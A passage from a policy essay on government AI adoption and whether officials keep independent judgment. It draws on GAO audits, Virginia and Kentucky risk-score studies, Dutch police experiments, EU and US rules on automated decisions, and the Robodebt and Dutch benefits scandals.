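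It is also unclear why a crisis would push a government towards AI. An agency whose AI had just failed in public would presumably want less of it. The more likely trigger is a failure blamed on slowness, such as a foreign attack on outdated computer systems or a terrorist plot that an agency noticed too late. Officials would then be under pressure to show they had modernised.

A harder objection is that a government that relies on AI may become reluctant to restrict the companies that supply it, because its own ministries would suffer. Early adoption could therefore make officials better at checking AI but less willing to limit it. A government without any AI expertise could depend on its suppliers even more, especially if it has to buy in an emergency from one or two companies. The objection does not show that waiting is better, but it identifies a drawback of gradual adoption that grows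 with every system an agency adds.

Vaintrob wants people outside the government to prepare for agencies adopting AI in a rush. They could organise teams of AI experts ready to join agencies in an emergency, and work out which mistakes a hurried agency is most likely to make. These preparations would make a delay in adoption less dangerous, but they wouldn't shorten it.

### Are agencies collecting what they learn?

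In the invented example, waiting was worth 45 or 13 depending on whether the ministry learned anything. US audits give some idea of which case is more realistic.

Officials at four large departments and agencies told GAO that they did not systematically record lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. The White House budget office had told agencies to share such knowledge through a common online repository. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

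The Department of Veterans Affairs tried an AI tool called SoKAT to support suicide prevention. It retired the tool in January 2023, after deciding that the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Officials did not write down what they had learned, so the teams behind the VA's several other AI purchases for preventing veteran suicide could not benefit from it.

The disaster agency FEMA had a similar problem with a system that identified damage in aerial images. Its staff found that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to make mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues, who might have relied on the system after the next hurricane. FEMA kept using the supplier for another year and had retired the system by February 2026.

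Two examples cannot show how often agencies lose such lessons. The finding about policies is stronger because it covers four whole agencies, including the Department of Defense. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

Some programmes did learn. Officials on the Pentagon's Maven programme studied costs over time and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that gives other agencies access to chatbots. The administration puts leading models through the same tests over time, partly to judge whether a new version justifies its higher price.

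Testing is difficult even for agencies that take it seriously. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet. An agency could therefore wait a year for a clear answer and get a test that is right only some of the time, like the one that made waiting slightly worse than adopting at once.

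Agencies also record too little about systems already in service. Brookings found that required risk information was missing for more than 85 percent of high-impact systems in use. Even if an agency has run the tests, officials elsewhere cannot learn from results they can't find.

### The Pentagon's oversight office

In 2022, about three years before it launched GenAI.mil, the Pentagon chose an office to oversee the responsible use of AI. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, according to an October 2026 GAO report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

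A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, including writing guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising meetings. During the break, four parts of the department had problems that more cooperation could have helped solve.

GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service.

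Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided yet who would monitor the system. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and the department had completed 35 of its 64 planned actions. But officials said they needed more access to people who understood the principles, and the office told GAO it was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. The Pentagon has since agreed to address the shortage.

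The Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, has also lost people who could help the department learn. It made significant cuts to its civilian staff after an order from the defense secretary in May 2025. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. The warning covers weapons in general, which include some of the Pentagon's AI projects.

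The Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI shows that leaders can speed up adoption while neglecting the separate work of learning to oversee the systems. It is not an example of an agency wasting a delay, but an agency that waits has no more reason to hire people for oversight unless someone tells it to.

### A year in Virginia

State governments could use a delay to write rules about which decisions officials may leave to AI. However, WVTF's *Delegate* (2026) reports that Virginia's legislators decided against regulating AI in their 2026 session after President Trump signed an order threatening the federal broadband funds of states that regulated it. A leading legislator has promised regulation in 2027.

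Virginia's legislative watchdog has meanwhile kept finding gaps in the state's oversight of its own AI use. In November 2025 it pointed to gaps in the state's registry of government AI uses, and state agencies were increasingly frustrated with the registry, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025). Eleven months later the watchdog found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks, according to Mirshahi's *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (2026).

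The watchdog also recommended an acceptable-use policy for state employees, since it is hard to hold them accountable for misuse without one. It found that the office that drafts Virginia's laws has limited expertise in technology law, which could make it harder for the office to advise legislators on AI. The watchdog's staff suggested that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than building that expertise. The planned regulation will probably cover chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, so it may do little to address how officials themselves use AI.

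Virginia cannot represent all fifty states, and a watchdog's job is to find faults. Having a watchdog still counts in Virginia's favour, because legislators now have a list of problems to fix. In its August 2026 strategy, which is so far only a plan, GAO (2026) also promises to learn from its own and others' experience with AI and to keep people involved in critical decisions.

US agencies have usually learned the most about AI by using it. Maven's officials discovered what their contracts lacked when they tried to enforce them, and VA staff found that SoKAT was not worth its price by running it. An agency that avoids AI altogether has to rely on lessons from others, many of whom are not writing them down. A ministry that wants to learn before it commits itself is likely to gain more from a small trial that it can end, with a written record of where the system failed, than from waiting another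 year.

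## Does human judgment survive once officials have AI advice?

Officials may ignore AI advice even after their agency has run a trial and signed a contract for it. This is hard to measure in a ministry, because nobody records what the minister would have decided without the advice. American criminal courts provide better evidence, because judges there have had statistical predictions about defendants for more than two decades and the courts record every sentence.

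The tools are much simpler than today's AI. A risk assessment is usually a checklist that adds up points for things such as age, past convictions and unemployment. The total shows how a defendant's risk of reoffending compares with that of others. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) counts 28 US states that used such tools at sentencing.

### Risk scores in Virginia

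Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and a new sentencing commission designed a risk score to select them. Courts statewide began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and would normally have been locked up.

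If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was usually probation, or a short jail term instead of prison. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the advice by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who were alike in almost everything except the recommendation. Those who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The advice clearly influenced judges, but they followed a recommendation for diversion in only 44 percent of cases and appeared to use the scores less over time.

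Judges also seem to have become harsher with offenders who were not recommended for leniency, although the state had meant the score only to spare low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before and after the change, using defendants who were not eligible for the score as a control group. They found no overall change in how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. Advice can therefore influence officials in ways its designers did not intend, even when officials do not defer to it.

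Crime did not fall, though it should have if judges had used the score to lock up the more dangerous offenders and release the safer ones. In the 2019 estimates, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gains in public safety.

### Why the judges disagreed

Age explains much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more, so being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible for what they do.

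After courts adopted the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations, so judges prevented almost three-quarters of it. They were pursuing an aim that the designers had left out of the score, and a more accurate prediction would not have changed their minds.

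Earlier research had assumed that judges' departures from an algorithm were mostly mistakes. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) suggested that using an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without adding to the jail population. Such estimates are too high if judges release some risky defendants on purpose.

Judges did not always use their discretion well. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But in the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

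Two features of the Virginia case made it easy for judges to resist the advice. First, the advice was not very good. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, so a judge who ignored the score lost little useful information. Second, courts do not compete for defendants, so a court that ignores its risk scores does not lose cases to one that follows them. The argument for forced deference is about officials who get excellent advice and face competitors who follow it, which was not the situation of Virginia's judges. Their experience does show that adoption alone need not lead to deference, even when the state prints the advice on the front page of the file.

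### Experiments with officials

Court records show what judges decided but not what they thought of the advice. For *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three short descriptions of a crime, such as the robbery of a cash machine, and had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places.

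The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which place they would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers usually flee in fast cars, for example, so officers favour the place near the motorway. The system randomly recommended the expected place to some participants and the other place to the rest. Some participants also got a one-sentence explanation.

| Average trust in the advice (1 to 7) | No explanation | With explanation |
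|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the advice more when it matched what they already believed, as if they were looking for confirmation. The explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, seems to be less of a risk in front-line police work than people feared.

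The table also supports a less comforting reading. Four is the middle of the scale, so on average officers leaned towards trusting the system even when it contradicted them. Greater trust also went with only a modest increase in following the advice. Each extra point raised the odds of following it by roughly 28 percent, an estimate that barely reached statistical significance. Trust in welcome advice was about 0.4 points higher than in unwelcome advice, a gap that would raise the odds by about 10 percent.

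The experiment cannot show how often the AI changed an officer's mind. Selten and colleagues excluded a group that received no advice from their analysis, so there is no baseline for what the other officers would have chosen alone. Only about 400 officers received the invitation, and fewer than a third of them ended up in the sample. The officers' choices in the survey also had no real consequences, such as someone escaping after a bad decision.

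Experiments on how people evaluate teachers give similar results. When a prediction of a teacher's performance conflicted with other evidence, participants were no more inclined to accept it from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

Practising judges may have the same weakness. Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment by Skeem and colleagues (2019) in which judges sentenced defendants in written cases. Seeing a risk assessment widened the sentencing gap between richer and poorer defendants, possibly because it brought to mind stereotypes about poor people.

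In all these experiments, people kept some judgment of their own but checked the advice unevenly. An official who questions only the recommendations she dislikes will catch some of the AI's errors and miss those that match her prejudices. She may also become more confident in a mistaken view, because the AI's advice looks like a second opinion.

Explanations do not seem to help people trust an AI system to the degree it deserves. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in text, in images and in both together on retired police officers and members of the public, who used an AI system for predicting crime. The combination raised the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions. No type of explanation brought either group's trust to the right level.

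### When blame favours following the advice

The desire to avoid blame makes officials slow to approve new systems, but once a system is in normal use, the same desire can make them reluctant to contradict it. An official who follows standard advice that turns out badly can say that she did what everyone does, but if she rejects the advice and is wrong, she will have to explain why she thought she knew better.

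Suppose an official must choose between the AI's recommendation and her own, and exactly one of them is right. The public loses the same amount whichever mistake she makes, so she should reject the advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. The penalties in the table are invented.

| | AI advice is new and suspect | AI advice is standard |
|---|---|---|
| Her penalty if she follows wrong advice | 10 | 2 |
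| Her penalty if she wrongly rejects good advice | 2 | 10 |
| She rejects the advice if its chance of being wrong is above | 17% | 83% |

She ignores advice she considers 80 percent likely to be right in the first case, and follows advice she considers 80 percent likely to be wrong in the second. Her character and knowledge are the same in both, and only her employer's expectations have changed. If she also has to write a memo whenever she departs from the advice, and she counts the effort as a loss of half a point, the second threshold rises to about 88 percent.

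There is some evidence of this effect from Virginia, which treated two kinds of advice differently. Judges who departed from the sentencing guidelines had to justify it in writing. When diversion was recommended, both diversion and the usual jail term counted as following the guidelines, so a judge could refuse the recommendation without giving a reason. Judges kept to the guidelines in about 80 percent of cases and followed the recommendation for diversion in 44 percent.

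The need for a written reason cannot explain the whole difference. The guidelines also give a range of sentences, which is easier to comply with than a single recommendation, and lawyers on both sides negotiate plea deals with the guidelines in mind. Still, Stevenson and Doleac doubt that policymakers can use risk scores to carry out a policy unless judges face a real penalty for departing from them. A government that wanted its officials to follow AI advice could create that penalty by adding a box to a form where officials must give their reasons for departing from the advice.

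Fear of blame had a more surprising effect on sentences for sex offenders. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for them that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants who scored just above the first cutoff than to those just below it. Yet overall, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent.

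Stevenson and Doleac think the score may have protected judges politically. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge. A judge can point to a low score if someone given a lenient sentence reoffends. In 2016, by contrast, Judge Aaron Persky gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault, and lost his job after a public campaign to remove him.

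If this explanation is correct, the score gave some judges more freedom to do what they already thought was right. The judges may instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had assumed, although the score only ranked offenders against one another and gave no probability of reoffending.

The protection also applies only when an official's decision matches the AI's advice. A judge who wants to be lenient is safer when the score is low but more exposed when it is high, because a critic can then say that she ignored a warning. AI advice would therefore make it easier for an official to act on her judgment when the AI agrees with her and harder when it disagrees, which is when independent judgment matters.

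### Who writes the advice

Officials who keep the final decision may still lose influence to the people who design the system. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis described a shift through three kinds of bureaucracy. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, police officers or caseworkers decide individual cases. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, they work through a computer's forms. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software handles the cases and its designers make the important choices. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises this shift as a gradual process in which agencies digitise one task after another.

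On this view, human judgment moves to different people. Someone still decides how much a defendant's youth should count, but she decides once for all defendants, without meeting any of them. In Virginia, the commission chose the point values and set the cutoff to meet the legislature's target of 25 percent. It moved the cutoff by three points in 2004. A 2013 revision dropped social and economic factors such as employment.

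This gives designers power only to the extent that officials respond to their changes. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the 2013 revision affected sentences, racial disparities or reoffending. But Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, found that changing the recommendations judges received altered their decisions, even though the accompanying predictions of whether a defendant would misbehave before trial stayed the same.

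The Kentucky result matters because a recommendation goes beyond predicting what a defendant will do. It also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which nobody can derive from the data. Whoever sets the recommendation is making a policy choice, which judges may accept as though it were part of the forecast. For a finance ministry, the equivalent would be moving from "receipts will fall by 2 percent" to "cut spending by 2 percent".

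In some agencies, the people who design these systems are themselves officials. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) studied the staff who work with data and algorithms in the Dutch police and found that they exercise discretion. Researchers have written far less about their discretion than about that of officers on the street. A police chief can at least ask these colleagues why they built a system as they did, and tell them to change it.

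That is much harder with a language model from an outside company. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that when AI agents gather evidence for a policy document, they make many small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it. For example, a model might leave a report on rural pensioners out of a summary, though no designer chose to exclude it, and the minister would not know the report exists. People then no longer make some of the judgments behind a policy, even though they still sign every document.

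This is an argument about how such systems work, and Rystrøm and colleagues did not test it on officials. They examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, using a language model to help sort them, and looked for tests that were realistic, specific to the public sector and informative about cost and fairness. No single benchmark met all their criteria, so an agency that wants to know how a model makes these small decisions will probably have to test it on its own files.

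### From scores to chatbots

A risk score is one number on a form, and the judge reads the rest of the file herself. Virginia's judges could resist the score partly because they had other information to weigh against it. A chatbot can summarise the file, list the options, recommend one and draft the reasons. An official who gets both the facts and the recommendation from the same system has less to check the recommendation against.

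Chatbots also give long explanations for their advice. In the 2025 policing experiment, one type of explanation made experienced people more trusting without improving their decisions. If fluent arguments from a chatbot have the same effect, officials may feel they have checked the advice when they have only read it. A retired officer looking at a crime prediction is in a different position from a minister reading a pension paper, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to run the experiment with ministers' staff.

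Chatbots could strengthen the preference for agreeable advice. A judge cannot ask for a different risk score, but an official who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question until she gets one she likes. She would still control the decision but would lose most of the benefit of asking.

Whether human judgment survives depends on whether the official already has a view. The Dutch police officers knew where robbers tend to flee, so they noticed when the system disagreed. Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT what "quantum" meant, and someone who needs a definition can't dispute the one they get. Ministers often take over a department they know little about, and they rely on advisers to tell them which questions matter. If those advisers have used the same chatbot, the minister may never hear an independent opinion.

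### Which decisions keep human judgment

Judges held most firmly to their own view when the decision involved a value that the score did not include. They had a settled belief about young offenders that better crime prediction could not prove wrong. Many political decisions also involve values that a forecast cannot settle. An AI system may forecast exactly how many pensioners would lose money from a reform, and a minister can still decide that the loss is unfair.

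Officials are more likely to lose their own judgment when everyone agrees on the aim and can soon see who was right. That is why the imaginary finance ministry stopped maintaining its own revenue model. Deferring to the AI on such questions may be sensible, provided someone can still recognise when it is wrong.

The evidence covers only short periods. Stevenson and Doleac's main comparison in Virginia ends two years after courts adopted the score for nonviolent offenders, and Albright's covers three years in Kentucky. The Dutch officers answered a single survey in the spring of 2021. Virginia's score also stayed much the same for about a decade, so judges had time to learn how little useful information it gave them. An official whose AI system improves every few months may instead find its advice informative and use it more each year.

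A two-year window also captures mostly people who learned their job without the advice. Virginia's judges had sentenced offenders for years before the tick appeared on the cover sheet, but their successors have seen it since their first day on the bench. Similarly, an economist who joins the finance ministry after the old forecasting model has gone will never have made her own forecast to compare with the AI's.

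## What could protect human judgment for longer than inertia does?

Few people would defend most of the obstacles that slow AI adoption in government, such as a contracting process that takes two years or a payment system written in COBOL, so reformers who remove them meet little resistance. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any internal requirement that holds up AI, but it cannot waive a statute. A limit on AI should therefore last longer if it has a basis in law and if there are people who will notice and object when someone tries to weaken it.

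Governments have already written several such limits. Most cover decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit or a visa, but not advice to policymakers.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, stops organisations from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. The third exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can pass a law that allows automated benefit decisions, as long as it includes safeguards.

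In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's, but the court held that the score itself could count as the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the court relied on a finding that the bank drew "strongly" on the scores and almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

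The court looked at how the bank used the score, regardless of who signed the refusal. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a software recommendation may be leaving decisions to the software. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, because officials who check every file will also nearly always agree if the recommendations are good.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover policy advice. It protects individuals when an organisation makes a decision about them, whereas a budget or a pension reform applies to everyone. A minister could sign a budget written entirely by AI without breaching Article 22.

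The rule has so far survived one attempt to weaken it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, another campaign group, cited the Dutch benefits scandal in its work on the package.

Several national governments also asked to keep the prohibition, and the governments' draft kept it, according to the Council of the EU's April 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*. But the draft loosened the exception for contracts by letting a company claim that it needed an automated decision even if a person could have made the same decision.

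EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* partly credits campaigners, academics and data protection authorities for the retreat, though EDRi is itself a campaign group and has an interest in saying so. The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Article 22 could still change, but anyone who wants to weaken it has to win a public argument first, which nobody had to do before cutting the staff who review the security of federal cloud services.

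### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Public bodies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also requires the companies to help those people guard against relying too much on the system.

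These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the EU adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline. Legislators can delay a deliberate limit, as they can a software project, even weeks before it takes effect.

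The Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the high-risk areas. Public benefits and policing are also high-risk areas, and the Act covers some AI that helps judges research and apply the law. It has no category for AI that helps a ministry choose a policy, and it excludes military uses.

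### The "principal basis" test

White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), directs US federal agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI, but it also adds requirements for high-impact uses. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it, assess its effects, and have someone who did not help develop it review the assessment. The agency must also train staff, monitor the system, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. It must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

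The memorandum's requirements have several exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited size and length are exempt. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its requirements for high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies.

The definition of "high-impact" gives agencies another way to avoid the requirements, because a system qualifies only if its output is a principal basis for a serious decision. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, finds the same wording in the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, although Brookings describes a broader test. The 2024 memorandum used the narrower wording in its formal definition and the broader wording in its list of uses that agencies had to presume were risky. The 2025 memorandum uses the narrower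 wording in both places.

The most detailed official account of the test concerns hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) gives the view of the government's personnel office, which he directs. Suppose AI summarises a job application and suggests rejecting it. If an official goes through the application herself and reaches her own conclusion, the AI output is generally not a principal basis for the rejection. If officials simply ratify the AI output, it is a principal basis, even if the procedure includes a review step. An official who copies the AI's reasons into her own file without checking them has not supplied an independent justification.

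This comes close to defining deference in an official rule, and an auditor could check the file for evidence of independent reasoning. But the test also gives agencies a reason to claim that their officials think for themselves, because the claim exempts them from the high-impact requirements, which might have revealed whether it was true. Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and the agencies decide which uses pass the test.

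The Department of Homeland Security has made heavy use of this discretion. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The department excluded those 46 mostly because it considered the AI a support for decisions.

One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department says ELITE's output is limited to address data and is not a principal basis for any decision. An officer still decides whether to act on an address, but the tool may affect which addresses she sees.

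The Department of Homeland Security missed the April 2026 deadline for its safeguards and published an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier entries on risk. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025. However, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact.

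Other departments have mostly kept their labels. Among the uses that Brookings could match between years, 85 percent of those flagged as risky in 2024 were still labeled high-impact in 2025. Eight other uses gained the label for the first time. The 32 downgraded uses included nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, some of which help the FBI sort threats. A high-impact label does not guarantee that the safeguards exist. MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

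The American limit has a weaker legal basis than Article 22 and a smaller constituency. A new administration can replace a memorandum, as Trump's did with Biden's, and Langevin notes that the new one dropped the right to opt out of some AI decisions. Few people outside specialist newsrooms and think tanks monitor the limit. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) observes that the published descriptions of AI uses are typically a single sentence, and that it would take "an eagle-eyed citizen" to find them.

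M-25-21 also does little about policy advice. Its list of presumed high-impact uses has 15 categories, ranging from traffic control to asylum, but none covers advice on budgets or legislation. Its general definition of high-impact AI is broad enough that an agency could apply it to an AI recommendation on public safety, but the memorandum doesn't specifically require this. Its definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. That exclusion could cover an AI summary at the top of a minister's briefing.

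### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

A scandal that harms many people at once can lead to a law and also create supporters for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits.

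Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, it calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It then generates a bill for A$3,900, although she owes nothing.

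Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It conceded in court in 2019 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, and later agreed to refunds and compensation.

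A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The ban on debts based only on averaging has lasted. The commission also recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, but more than a year later the government was still consulting on it.

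The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose applications for closer inspection, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and the authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care.

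A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, parliament for passing a harsh law, and judges for upholding it. The government resigned a month later. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The highest administrative court had already abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule in 2019, and the government has since opened a public register of its algorithms.

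The Dutch case shows the limits of human review. Officials examined the applications that the model selected, but Amnesty International found that the officials received no explanation for the selections. A rule against fully automated decisions might not have helped these parents, because people took part in the process. Unlike Australia, which had removed people from a step where they had been useful, the Netherlands kept officials involved but gave them a harsh rule to apply and a biased list of applications to check.

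Both scandals had many identifiable victims, whom lawyers could represent and journalists could interview. Bad policy advice rarely produces such victims. If a finance ministry follows AI advice and cuts the wrong programme, the harm spreads over millions of people, and none of them can show that a human adviser would have given different advice. Legislators who respond to scandals will therefore keep writing rules about individual decisions.

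Governments also cancel systems without publicly explaining why. By July 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated, on a scale of one to five, how likely a person was to abscond. FedScoop quotes a Brookings researcher who guesses that the score did not help officers as intended. ICE retired it soon after the deadline for safeguards, so the burden of meeting them may have contributed. But an agency that gives no reason for dropping one score can introduce another.

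### Officials who can refuse

People in government can check abuses of power even when they are no better than software at the task. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

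Nixon needed other people to carry out his plan, and they declined. If software chose whom to audit and wrote the letters, a president would need only the cooperation of whoever controlled the software. Kulveit and colleagues expect some rulers to welcome depending on fewer people.

An abusive order is more likely to meet a refusal when it needs the help of more people. If it needs 50 officials and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 92 percent. If automation reduces the 50 officials to five, the chance falls to 23 percent. This assumes that officials decide independently, when in practice they watch what their colleagues do. One refusal may also fail to stop the order if a superior can find someone more willing.

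Robodebt is evidence against relying on officials to resist unlawful orders. Many officials worked on the scheme and lawyers had warned that it was unlawful, but it still ran for years. Officials can also obstruct a government that is acting lawfully, so a general power to resist is hard to defend in a democracy. Narrower laws could avoid much of that problem by protecting staff who refuse unlawful orders and requiring a second office to approve sensitive actions, such as opening a tax investigation.

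Companies could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, but a government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. These refusals protect people only if the user cannot easily replace or modify the software, so the law also needs to require them.

### Is human review worth requiring?

If the law requires human review, officials may simply sign off on the algorithm's advice. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed tools look safer than they are. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to adopt it.

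Agencies could gather such evidence by planting errors. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice. A benefits office could slip 50 wrong recommendations into a month's files, count how many its officials catch, and correct all of them before any payment goes out. Catching only two would suggest that officials were signing files without reviewing them. This test would distinguish careful agreement from deference far better than the overall rate of agreement does.

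Another objection is that people may be worse at the task than the tool. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the tool's errors but also overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions. Whether the review reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the tool is wrong.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Tool wrong 5% of the time | Tool wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 50 | 10 |
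| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 24 |

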